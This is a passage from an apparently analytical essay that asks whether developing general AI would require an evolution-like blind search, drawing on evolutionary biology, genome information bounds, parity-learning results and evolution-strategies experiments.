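*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) turned Carter's reasoning into a statistical estimate. It used the dates of a fixed set of evolutionary steps to estimate their waiting times. The four-step version used the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. Before taking the dates into account, the paper gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time, from the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10^19 years.

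These starting assumptions gave an 18% probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1% chance of completing all four steps. Taking the dates into account lowered that probability to 0.03%. It also lowered the probability that the chance is better than one in 10^12, from 39% to 1.4%.

This is a large shift, but it depends heavily on how much weight extremely slow steps had to begin with, because the dates count against very fast steps and can't separate slow steps from extremely slow ones. In a three-step version, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to cap the average waiting times at about 40 billion years to leave even a 10% probability that the chance of success exceeds one in ten. They considered such a cap unreasonable given how little anyone knows about these steps. That is fair, but it means that much of the pessimism comes from ignorance about biology. Switching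 to self-indication reverses the result.

Even a correct estimate of how likely intelligence was to evolve would be more useful for judging whether intelligent aliens exist than for judging how hard AI is to develop. The origin of life, complex cells and sex all came before brains, and an AI developer doesn't have to repeat them. If intelligence was unlikely to evolve mainly because those three steps were unlikely, its low odds don't make AI harder to develop.

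*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) questions whether there were any hard steps. It first presents evidence for the model. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by only a factor of two to three, much as the model predicts.

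The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. Some repeats may have left no trace. Plants and algae descend from cells that took in photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them. The first lineage to succeed may also take all the available room, or change the environment so that no other lineage can repeat the step.

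One explanation for why humans evolved so late is that the air wasn't breathable earlier, a delay Carter didn't consider. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long term, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or about 9% of Earth's history.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of this idea. When they allowed two late transitions to begin only once oxygen was high enough, fast rates became much more plausible, but over 60% of the probability stayed on rates that give intelligence less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving. They also argued that an alternative has to explain why several different steps took so long. Mills and colleagues try to do this by proposing a separate environmental limit for each step. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their account requires the rise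 in oxygen itself to have been likely. But they do weaken the inference from intelligence's late arrival to its improbability, on which most of the argument rested.

### Animals that became clever separately

Repeated evolution is better evidence because selection effects don't produce it. Observers will always find that every ability they needed to exist evolved at least once among their ancestors, but their existence doesn't require the same ability to evolve again in another lineage.

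The octopus is the most striking case of intelligence that evolved separately from ours. Its last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved large brains and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours over 300 million years ago, make tools and hide food from thieves.

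Recent evidence suggests that birds and mammals separately evolved the brain circuits behind their intelligence. Mammals do much of their thinking in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds have no such sheet, but in the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found similar circuits in a bird brain region made of unlayered clusters, and concluded that both groups had inherited them from a shared ancestor. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tested this by tracking when and where the neurons of these circuits form in chick, gecko and mouse embryos. The finished circuits are much alike, but their neurons form at different times and in different brain regions in birds and mammals.

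A companion study by Zaremba and colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), found that birds build similar circuits from different types of cell. But birds and mammals share the neurons that damp down activity, and a third study found shared stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. The chick, gecko and mouse work also concerns sensory circuits, so it is only indirect evidence that bird intelligence evolved separately.

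The intelligence of crows and octopuses is good evidence that evolving a crow's abilities from a simple nervous system isn't extremely hard. It doesn't show that the simple nervous system was easy to evolve. Nervous systems appear to have evolved only once in the ancestry of all these animals, and their worm-like common ancestor may have had some rare feature that made later brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. A crow's intelligence might also depend on a brain design that can't evolve into anything like human intelligence.

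| Stage | Did it happen more than once? | What the evidence supports | Would an AI search have to repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life, complex cells | No confirmed second case | Could be easy or extremely hard | No |
| First nervous systems | No known second case among these animals | Could be easy or extremely hard | Perhaps in part |
| Simple nervous systems to crows and octopuses | Yes | Probably not extremely hard, given the ancestor | Yes |
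| Apes to humans | No confirmed second case | Probably at most one hard step | Yes |

The step from apes to humans is the hardest to judge. No other living species has reached our level of intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the step was difficult, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many animals extinct, perhaps including the Neanderthals, who may have been nearly as intelligent as we are.

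Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that symbolic language and the genetic code were both hard to evolve. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and in both cases the code helps to specify its own interpreter, so the two have to develop together. That would leave few intermediate stages for selection to favor. The conjecture is reasonable, but they support it with a theoretical model and don't estimate how unlikely this joint development was.

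Even very bad luck at this last step might not add much to the total compute. There were fewer than ten million humans before farming. Simulating ten million brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each, for the six million years since the chimpanzee split, would take about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. If only one attempt in a million succeeded, and each could start from a saved population of apes, the attempts would take about 2 × 10^42 FLOP in total, or twenty times the anchor. The total would reach 10^47 FLOP only if the million-to-one luck came near the beginning, for instance in a first nervous system that happened to suit later growth, and if nobody could tell a good start from a bad one without running the whole search.

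## How much specific structure does a general intelligence need?

The strong search thesis requires general intelligence to depend on some rare structure. Whatever structure evolution found for the human brain has to fit in the genome, which has three billion letters of DNA at two bits each, or 750 megabytes.

### What fits in the genome

A full list of the brain's connections would take about 600,000 times more information than the genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, assumed 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so the full list takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, could hold a complete list, and the wiring hardly varies between closely related worms.

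The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. The rest of the brain's detail has to come from the growth process, chance and experience.

The useful content of the genome is probably well below 750 megabytes. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) cites evidence that less than 15% of the genome is under detectable selection, or less than about 110 megabytes. Some of that part is redundant, because different DNA sequences can do the same job, and it has to build livers and immune systems as well as brains. The rest of the genome could still hold a fair amount of information, spread very thinly.

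Cotra based another of her anchors on this comparison. Her genome anchor assumes that a transformative model needs about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, or about 750 million. Her estimates based on scaling up existing networks centre on 3 × 10^14 parameters. The estimates differ because today's networks store what they learn in the same parameters that training starts from, while the genome stores only the starting design. A language model's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much design it needs.

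### How fast selection can add information

Selection adds information to a genome by removing some variants and keeping others. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring and two survive to replace them, survival can add at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. Four offspring allow one bit and sixteen allow three. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from half blue eyes and half brown to all blue. All the traits under selection in a species share this limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and put the rate for mammals at roughly one bit per generation.

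The six million years since the split from chimpanzees amount to about 300,000 generations of 20 years. At one bit of information per generation, selection could have added 300,000 bits, or about 40 kilobytes. That total would have to cover all the differences from our common ancestor, including upright walking and hairlessness.

Worden thinks the real rate is usually much lower. He imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages, each of which raises fitness by 2%. Each stage starts in one individual in 16 and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. The whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

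Worden applies the same reasoning to the brain's entire history. If selection added a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain, it could have added ten million bits over about 100 million generations. That is 1.25 megabytes, about as much text as a 25,000-line computer program. Human brains grew rapidly only during the last two million years. Worden counts this as 10,000 generations, which looks like a slip, since 20-year generations would make it 100,000. His conclusion still holds, because even at a full bit per generation for the brain alone, the human addition would be about 1% of the total.

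The limit itself is less secure. The physicist David MacKay found in 1999 that a population that reproduces sexually can gain about √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 10^8 bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation. MacKay assumed that each gene adds a small amount to fitness regardless of the others. Worden calls this assumption absurd, because a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme is missing, and an eye or a brain needs many parts that work together. He also concedes that his own proof isn't rigorous. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, the first step of Yudkowsky's version did not seem to agree with a computer simulation.

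Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different genomes away from what chance alone would produce. The information gained per generation is at most k × N × C, where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones, and C measures how much fitness varies. C is zero if all individuals are equally fit, and one bit if half the genotypes have all the offspring. Earlier limits were close to C alone, so the new bound is looser by a factor of about N.

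A population can approach the looser bound only if selection on each site is weak. Strong selection mostly makes a useful mutation spread faster, while weak selection changes which mutations eventually take over, and does so much more efficiently. In one simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each, selection held only 0.088 bits per site, which added up to 88 bits across the genome.

| Assumed rate | Bits per generation | Total over 300,000 generations |
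|---|---|---|
| Worden's sense-organ example | 0.03 | about 1 kilobyte |
| One bit for the whole species | 1 | about 40 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' bound, with N = 10,000 and C = 0.03 | 600 | about 22 megabytes |

Hledík and colleagues think a gain at the highest of these rates is unlikely, because some selection was surely strong and some later reversed direction. But many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, so 40 kilobytes isn't a safe upper limit. It is a reasonable guess if the important changes had to work together, but probably too low if their effects mostly added up.

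Even a firm limit of 40 kilobytes would not show that the human design was easy to find. The number of bits measures how specific a design is, but the difficulty of finding it depends on whether there are stepping stones, as with the 100 switches in the toy puzzle. The 40 kilobytes also describe only changes to an ape that already worked, so an engineer starting from nothing may have to supply much more.

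A very small change could also matter a great deal. Worden discusses a theory by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and others that human grammar rests on one mental operation, "merge", which appeared in a single event within the last 200,000 years. He supposes that merge needed 24 bits of new design and that about 10,000 people were alive at the time, which gives a chance of about one in 2,000 that one of them had it by luck. Worden rejects the theory partly for this reason. His rejection seems too quick, because 200,000 years is about 10,000 generations, each with some new mutations. If the theory is right, one of the most important differences between people and apes could take only 24 bits to specify.

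### The case for rich innate structure

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that learning plays a smaller part than AI researchers tend to assume. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Learning builds on this innate behaviour. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so they are born able to make maps but have to learn what each one contains.

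Zador also thinks that "learning" is a misleading name for training a network. Training has to supply both what evolution gives a child and what the child then learns, so it needs far more examples than a child does. On this view, networks may need so much data because they start without what evolution has built into an animal, and that need isn't a sign that they lack some secret learning rule.

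He concluded that a machine able to do what people do would have to be built on the same principles as a brain, and that scaling up the methods of 2019 seemed unlikely to reach even the intelligence of a mouse. As evidence, he pointed out that AI could not match a four-year-old at language, reasoning or common sense. Language models now far outperform a four-year-old at language and reasoning, though their designers gave them no built-in grammar or brain-like wiring plan. His argument is stronger for physical skills, where progress has been slower.

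Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a small genome can hold much useful behaviour, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used two networks, one to perform a task and a much smaller one to serve as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced a complete large network.

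They trained the large network for a while, adjusted the small one to reproduce the large one's connections, and then used the small one to generate a new large network. For the simplest task, recognising handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times. They then measured how well a newly generated network performed before it was trained.

| Task | Size of the small network | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
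|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1/322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1/1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1/92 | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on either task. On the video game BeamRider, initial performance was still excellent when the small network was about 3,500 times smaller than the large one. In a simulation of a running animal, networks trained without a genome often learned to make the animal tumble or slide on its back, while those with a genome learned to make it run normally.

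This is good evidence that a small genome can hold a lot of skill, but weaker evidence for a special way of learning. On the photographs, the generated networks started with higher scores but improved no faster than networks that had reached the same score from a random start. Starting from the digit genome slowed learning to recognise clothes, but a genome trained on photographs helped with house numbers, mainly through the network's first layers, which detect simple visual features.

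The compression is also far smaller than the 600,000-fold difference in size between the human genome and a full list of the brain's connections. That may not matter much, because the smallest possible genome in this scheme grows only logarithmically with the number of neurons. More importantly for the search thesis, directed training could find compact innate structure in these tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both networks because it was more efficient than an evolutionary search.

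### A general design made larger

The opposing case is that the human brain is mostly a bigger version of an ordinary primate brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its size. The number of neurons therefore gives no evidence that human intelligence needed a radically new design.

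Zador argues for innate structure but finds no evidence that human brains use any basic principle that mouse brains lack. The visual and auditory areas of the cortex have similar wiring, which suggests that one general circuit can serve many purposes. Worden likewise concludes from his speed limit on evolution that human brains gained more circuits but few new kinds of circuit.

Size can't be the whole explanation. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Its cerebral cortex has about a third as many neurons as ours. A brain's ability to grow larger may itself depend on good design. Rodent neurons get bigger as rodent brains do, so a rodent with our 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Primate brains can add neurons without this disproportionate growth.

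The neurons themselves also differ. *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (Gadye, 2025) describes an experiment on stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in the human line. Chimpanzee neurons grown in a dish put out only one or two neurites, the fibres that connect neurons, but grew more when researchers added the human DNA. Experiments on cells in a dish can't show whether this is an important change in design or just another way to make the network bigger.

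The biology suggests that getting from an ape to a person took little new structure. It is much weaker evidence of how much structure an ape already has. Someone who believes general intelligence needs a rare structure can still argue that this structure evolved in the first mammals or earlier.

### Do different networks end up alike?

Artificial networks offer a more direct test, because researchers can vary the design and see what changes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different designs, data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each input. For every picture in a set, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to each of two networks and calculated the fraction that were the same, so identical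 neighbours give a score of 1.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16. They suggested that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best of them. They considered this roughly in line with the view that scale is enough, but added that some methods need much more data and computation than others.

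Later work weakened the claim about pictures and text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2025 that found limits. One found that agreement depended on how much information the two kinds of data shared, and another found weaker agreement for models of three-dimensional shapes.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise simply because networks get bigger. Wider networks can look alike by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and measured how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, one common measure of overall similarity had a correlation with the language model's ability of 0.86 before the correction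 and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, so they concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close together, but not in how far apart things are.

Koepke and colleagues found that even this agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be any other cars, but with 15 million, a vision model can find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make. As the set grew, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models became much weaker.

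*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, arguing that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about, so two networks could match without both representing the same reality. This counts against the more ambitious claim about reality, but matters less to the question of whether design makes a difference.

The most useful comparison for this question is between networks of different designs trained on the same kind of data. The evidence for convergence has held up better here. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the researchers added pictures. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also reports evidence of convergence among models that predict how a scene will change, though the models' architecture limited that convergence.

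However, similar representations among strong models don't show that every design can reach the same performance, because the comparison leaves out designs that never became strong. The similarity is even compatible with the structure claim, since what strong models share might be exactly what intelligence needs. But if so, gradient descent produced that structure in many separate training runs without anyone specifying it, which counts against the signal claim. The main limitation is that all these models are neural networks, and the tests mostly compare how they represent pictures and text. If the missing structure is a way of planning, or of learning from very few examples, networks could represent pictures identically and still lack it.

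## When does training turn into blind search?

If general intelligence needs a structure that current networks lack, whether training could find it depends largely on how many changes must be made together before the score improves. Selection and gradient descent both get stuck where changes help only in combination, as in the toy puzzle when the score stays flat until every switch is right.

### A formula for the search thesis

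Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, put a price on this. Raj's thesis is that a learner can efficiently learn only those goals for which it already has the right built-in knowledge. It can acquire missing built-in knowledge only by changing itself blindly and testing the result. The cost depends on three quantities:

- C is the number of bits the search has to find.
- R is the number of bits that must be right together before a candidate does any better.
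- κ (kappa) is the cost of testing a candidate, per bit it has gained so far.

Each step of the search finds R bits, so there are C/R steps. R bits have 2^R possible settings, and Raj assumes that the search tests all of them at every step. A candidate at step i has R × i bits, so each test costs κ × R × i. Adding up the steps gives 2^R × κ × R × (1 + 2 + … + C/R). Raj counts only half of the last step, since the search will typically find the answer about halfway through it, and the total becomes

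cost = ½ × 2^R × κ × C²/R

For a human-like learner, Raj set C at 400 million bits, because estimates of the useful information in the human genome run from 200 to 800 million. Testing a complete candidate takes 25 years, long enough to see whether it learns what an average person learns by 25. That makes κ about 0.6 × 10^-7 years per bit. Search effort is measured in agent-years, where one agent-year is one candidate living for one year.

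| R | Candidates tested at each step | Cost in agent-years | Cost in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10^10 | 3 × 10^32 |
| 30 | 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^39 |
| 60 | 10^18 | 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^48 |

Raj worked out only the middle row. The last column assumes that every candidate computes as fast as a human brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second.

R matters far more than C. Doubling C quadruples the computation needed for the search, while doubling R from 30 to 60 multiplies it by about 500 million. Even at R = 1, the search would need about fifteen times the computation that 1% of the world's yearly energy could supply. Better chips or quicker tests might close that gap, but no plausible improvement would make the search feasible at R = 60.

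With a billion candidates alive at once, the R = 30 search would take 170 million years. The resemblance to evolution's timescale is not evidence for the model, because Raj chose 30 to make 2^R match a population of a billion. An R of about 34 would reproduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

Raj presents the principles behind the formula as hypotheses, without proving them. The crucial one is that missing built-in knowledge can come only from blind change. People who expect training or research to find that knowledge would deny this. Raj also concludes that an AI could not quickly produce a series of ever more powerful AIs, but this follows only if an AI that understands its own design would still have to change it blindly.

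The formula can underestimate or overestimate the search required. Testing 2^R candidates is enough only if the searcher knows which R bits to set. If those bits could be anywhere among the 400 million, there would be 8 × 10^16 pairs to try even at R = 2. But the model also leaves out sexual reproduction, which can shorten the search by combining improvements that arose in different individuals. So the formula shows how steeply the amount of search rises with R, but it isn't a good estimate of how much search evolving a mind would take. The value of R for general intelligence is unknown.

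### The same cliff in a neural network

Researchers can study this problem in neural networks using tasks with a known R. The standard one is sparse parity. The input is n random bits, and the answer is "odd" if an odd number of the bits in k fixed positions are 1, and "even" otherwise. The learner isn't told which positions matter and has to work out the rule from many inputs and their answers.

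With n = 100, there are 7.5 × 10^7 possible sets of positions when k = 5, and about 5 × 10^20 when k = 20. Partly correct guesses do no better than chance. Someone who has found four of the five positions will still predict the answer correctly only half the time, because the fifth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changes the answer whenever it is 1.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved that the gradient carries almost no information about the true rule when that rule is one of many uncorrelated candidates. With H candidates, the variance of the gradient across possible true rules is at most G²/H, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. For parity on 30 bits, where any subset of the bits might be the hidden one, H is about a billion, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever rule is true.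 Rounding errors and sampling noise can easily hide the difference. The result holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help. In the paper's experiment, a simple network learned parities of short inputs, but at around 30 bits it did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) points out that a weak gradient only means that all the candidate rules score about the same, so a proof that a task is unlearnable must also show that they score badly. This is true for parity, because nearly every incorrect rule gives the wrong answer half the time.

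Gradient descent succeeds when k is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on inputs of up to 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. Every kind learned the rule within 100,000 steps in at least some runs. The error usually stayed flat for most of training and then dropped suddenly.

Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this is not a lucky guess after a long blind search, though it looks like one. None of a million training runs succeeded unusually early, though some would have if success came from lucky guesses. How long a run took depended mostly on the network's starting parameters, and much less on the random examples it saw. Making the network wider stopped helping after a point, whereas a random search would keep getting faster with more guesses in parallel.

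The networks were making progress that the error didn't show. In a simple case that Barak and colleagues analysed, the gradient is slightly larger for the hidden positions than for the others, and repeated steps amplify the difference. For a fixed k, the initial difference shrinks in proportion to n^(-(k-1)/2), so detecting it takes a number of examples that grows as n^(k-1). That number is close to a known lower limit for methods that learn from noisy averages. Gradient descent on sparse parity therefore has a signal to follow, but the computation it needs rises with k almost as steeply as in a blind search.

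The difficulty comes from the method as much as the problem. Each example gives one linear equation about which positions matter, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For 100 bits, a computer can solve these equations in roughly a million operations, even when k is 20. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that networks trained by gradient descent on individual examples can in principle solve parity efficiently too. So someone who recognises the problem as a set of linear equations can solve it where ordinary training fails. However, this works only if the answers are reliable. If even a small share are wrong, no fast general method is known, and cryptographers have built codes on the assumption that none exists.

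### Adding the missing steps

Training no longer fails abruptly if the data contain intermediate answers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small pictures at a time, each of a line, and trained it to report whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. When they trained it only on the final answer, it learned the task for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also told it which way each line sloped, it learned the task in 2,500 steps for every number of pictures they tried. Judging the slopes and working out whether the count was odd or even were each easy to learn, but combining three slopes was enough to make training on the final answer alone fail.

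Kim and Suzuki did something similar with 64-bit inputs and 32 hidden positions. They split the calculation into 31 steps, each of which combines two earlier bits. There are 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 positions out of 64. But with the 31 intermediate answers available, the learner only has to find the right pair at each step, which leaves fewer than 140,000 possibilities in total. Kim and Suzuki proved that a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can then learn the rule in one gradient step.

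They compared four ways of training such a network on 100,000 examples:

- Training on the final answer alone left it no better than chance.
- Training on the intermediate answers, while it built on its own earlier outputs, also failed, because its mistakes accumulated.
- Training on the intermediate answers, with the correct earlier steps as input, solved the task.
- Letting it build on its own outputs also solved the task if a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

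Intermediate steps lower R, but something has to supply them. In this case, somebody had to know the 32 positions to write down the intermediate answers. Human writing may be such useful training data partly because it contains so many intermediate steps.

It's an open question how many real tasks contain puzzles like this. Gradient descent has worked for language, images and many games, which suggests either that the abilities networks have learned so far involve few large leaps or that the data supplied the steps in between. That success is much weaker evidence about abilities they haven't learned. Parity also tests only one way an objective can fail, which is by giving the search no direction. An objective can also lead the search in the wrong direction.

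A directed method can sometimes learn a function even when the gradient is zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tried to learn a function shaped like a staircase, whose slope is zero on every step. Ordinary gradient descent failed, but a different rule for making small adjustments learned the function efficiently. The signal claim holds only if every directed method fails, so the failure of one method doesn't establish it.

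### What is a gradient worth?

A rough calculation shows how much a gradient saves compared with evolution strategies, the methods that score many noisy copies of a network.

Each copy gives one number, which shows roughly how the score changes in one random direction. A network with d parameters has d independent directions. If N copies contribute to an estimate of the gradient, the error in the estimate is about √(d/N) times as large as the gradient itself, so a good estimate takes more than d copies. For a model with a billion parameters, that is over a billion runs of the model, while computing the gradient directly takes about as much computation as three runs. The search can use fewer copies and smaller steps, but it then needs correspondingly more steps.

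In theory, evolution strategies seemed unlikely to work on large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which the complexity of exploring by changing parameters grows with the square of their number. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more altered copies of a model, even though their models had at most a few million parameters.

Qiu and colleagues then used the method to fine-tune language models with up to eight billion parameters, and needed only 30 copies per step. The task, Countdown, is to reach a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. They compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, the usual method for such tasks, which makes successful answers more likely.

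| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best result with reinforcement learning | With evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

These results are striking for a method that gets so little information from each trial. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes it as competitive with reinforcement learning in many domains, including mathematical reasoning.

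The likely explanation is that the calculation above assumes all d directions matter. If only a few affect the score much, the number of copies needed depends on those few. Pretraining seems to produce models like this, which would also explain why Gan and Isola's random guessing worked. The comparison also favors evolution strategies because reinforcement learning, too, gets little information from each attempt. In this task, its only feedback is how good the final answer was.

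Gradient-free search needs far more copies of the model when it does the pretraining itself, as in the experiment by Sarkar and colleagues. They judged methods that use only one random direction per step unsuitable for pretraining. Their main advance was to restrict the noise in each copy to a simple pattern, which made training over a hundred times faster for large models and populations. This reduces the compute needed for each trial, but not the number of trials. Their proof that the update approaches the true gradient requires the noise to shrink faster than 1/√d as models grow. With noise well above that level, the update grows without limit for some smooth objectives.

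### How rare are trained networks?

The most extreme alternative to gradient descent is to draw all the parameters at random. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how often this would produce a model that behaves like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. They started from the trained parameters, moved in many random directions, and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed noticeably. From these distances they calculated how much of the parameter space gives similar predictions. They estimated that a random draw from the distribution used to initialize the model would produce such a model about once in 10^360,000,000 tries.

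That number is very uncertain, and Scherlis and Belrose say it's unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. It comes to about 39 bits per parameter, while computers commonly store a parameter in 32 bits or fewer, so guessing every stored bit at random would have better odds. The estimate also covers only networks close to this particular one, and many others may predict text equally well. But correcting for these problems is unlikely to bring the number of tries anywhere near 10^41, even for Pythia 31M, a tiny model that writes poorly.

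Chiang and colleagues (2022) tested a method called Guess & Check on small networks. It draws random parameters until a network fits the training examples. According to Scherlis and Belrose's summary, the networks it found did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks.

This doesn't show how long the guessing takes on a hard task, but it does suggest that gradient descent isn't mainly responsible for networks' ability to handle new examples. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes that ability to the architecture. Networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training examples usually fits new ones too. The effect persisted with a different measure of error but disappeared with an architecture built to have no bias toward simple functions.

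Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a mathematical reason. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, but the learner uses a much larger one of width W and depth D. If the learner picks at random from all the large networks that fit n examples, its chance of a wrong prediction on a new example is at most about w × d × W × D / n, ignoring less important factors. Doubling W doubles this limit, even though it roughly quadruples the number of parameters. This is because a small solution fits inside a large network in very many ways, so networks that contain it greatly outnumber those that fit the examples by accident.

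Nobody could run this procedure on a large network, as Madhow and Wang acknowledge, because finding even one network that fits would take too long. But the result helps separate what the architecture contributes from what the gradient contributes. A good architecture makes useful solutions common among those that fit the data, and the gradient makes it possible to reach one. Replacing gradient descent with blind search would mostly lose the second benefit. An architecture that favours simple functions is also a kind of built-in structure that people have already found.

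### Whatever can evolve can be learned

Evolution can turn into blind search in the same way that training can. In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of what evolution can find in a reasonable time. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes his model, in which an organism is a function r that responds to each situation x with +1 or −1. An ideal function f gives the best response. The organism's performance is the average of r(x) × f(x), which is 1 if the organism always responds correctly and 0 if it is right half the time.

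Each generation produces mutants, and selection favours those that do better on a sample of situations. A type of behaviour is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal behaviour, and if the population size and number of generations it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that this is equivalent to a restricted form of learning in which the learner never sees individual examples. It can only choose a function G and ask for the average of G(x) × f(x), which it receives with a small error. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) calls such a question a correlational statistical query. With general statistical queries, the learner can ask for the average of any function of the situation and the correct response.

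*Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) sets out the equivalence in both directions. An organism's performance is itself an average of this kind, so a learner can easily simulate the whole evolutionary process by querying the performance of each mutant. Simulating a learner through evolution is harder. Feldman designed mutations that spread or die out depending on whether a particular average is above some threshold, so that selection in effect answers the learner's queries. According to *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010), replacing exact averages with such thresholds adds only a modest number of queries. That paper also extended the equivalence to ideal functions that change over time.

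Evolution in Valiant's sense is therefore no more powerful than learning, and it is weaker than some kinds of learning. For example, parity rules are uncorrelated with one another, so selection can't efficiently find a large one, although a learner that sees individual examples can solve for it.

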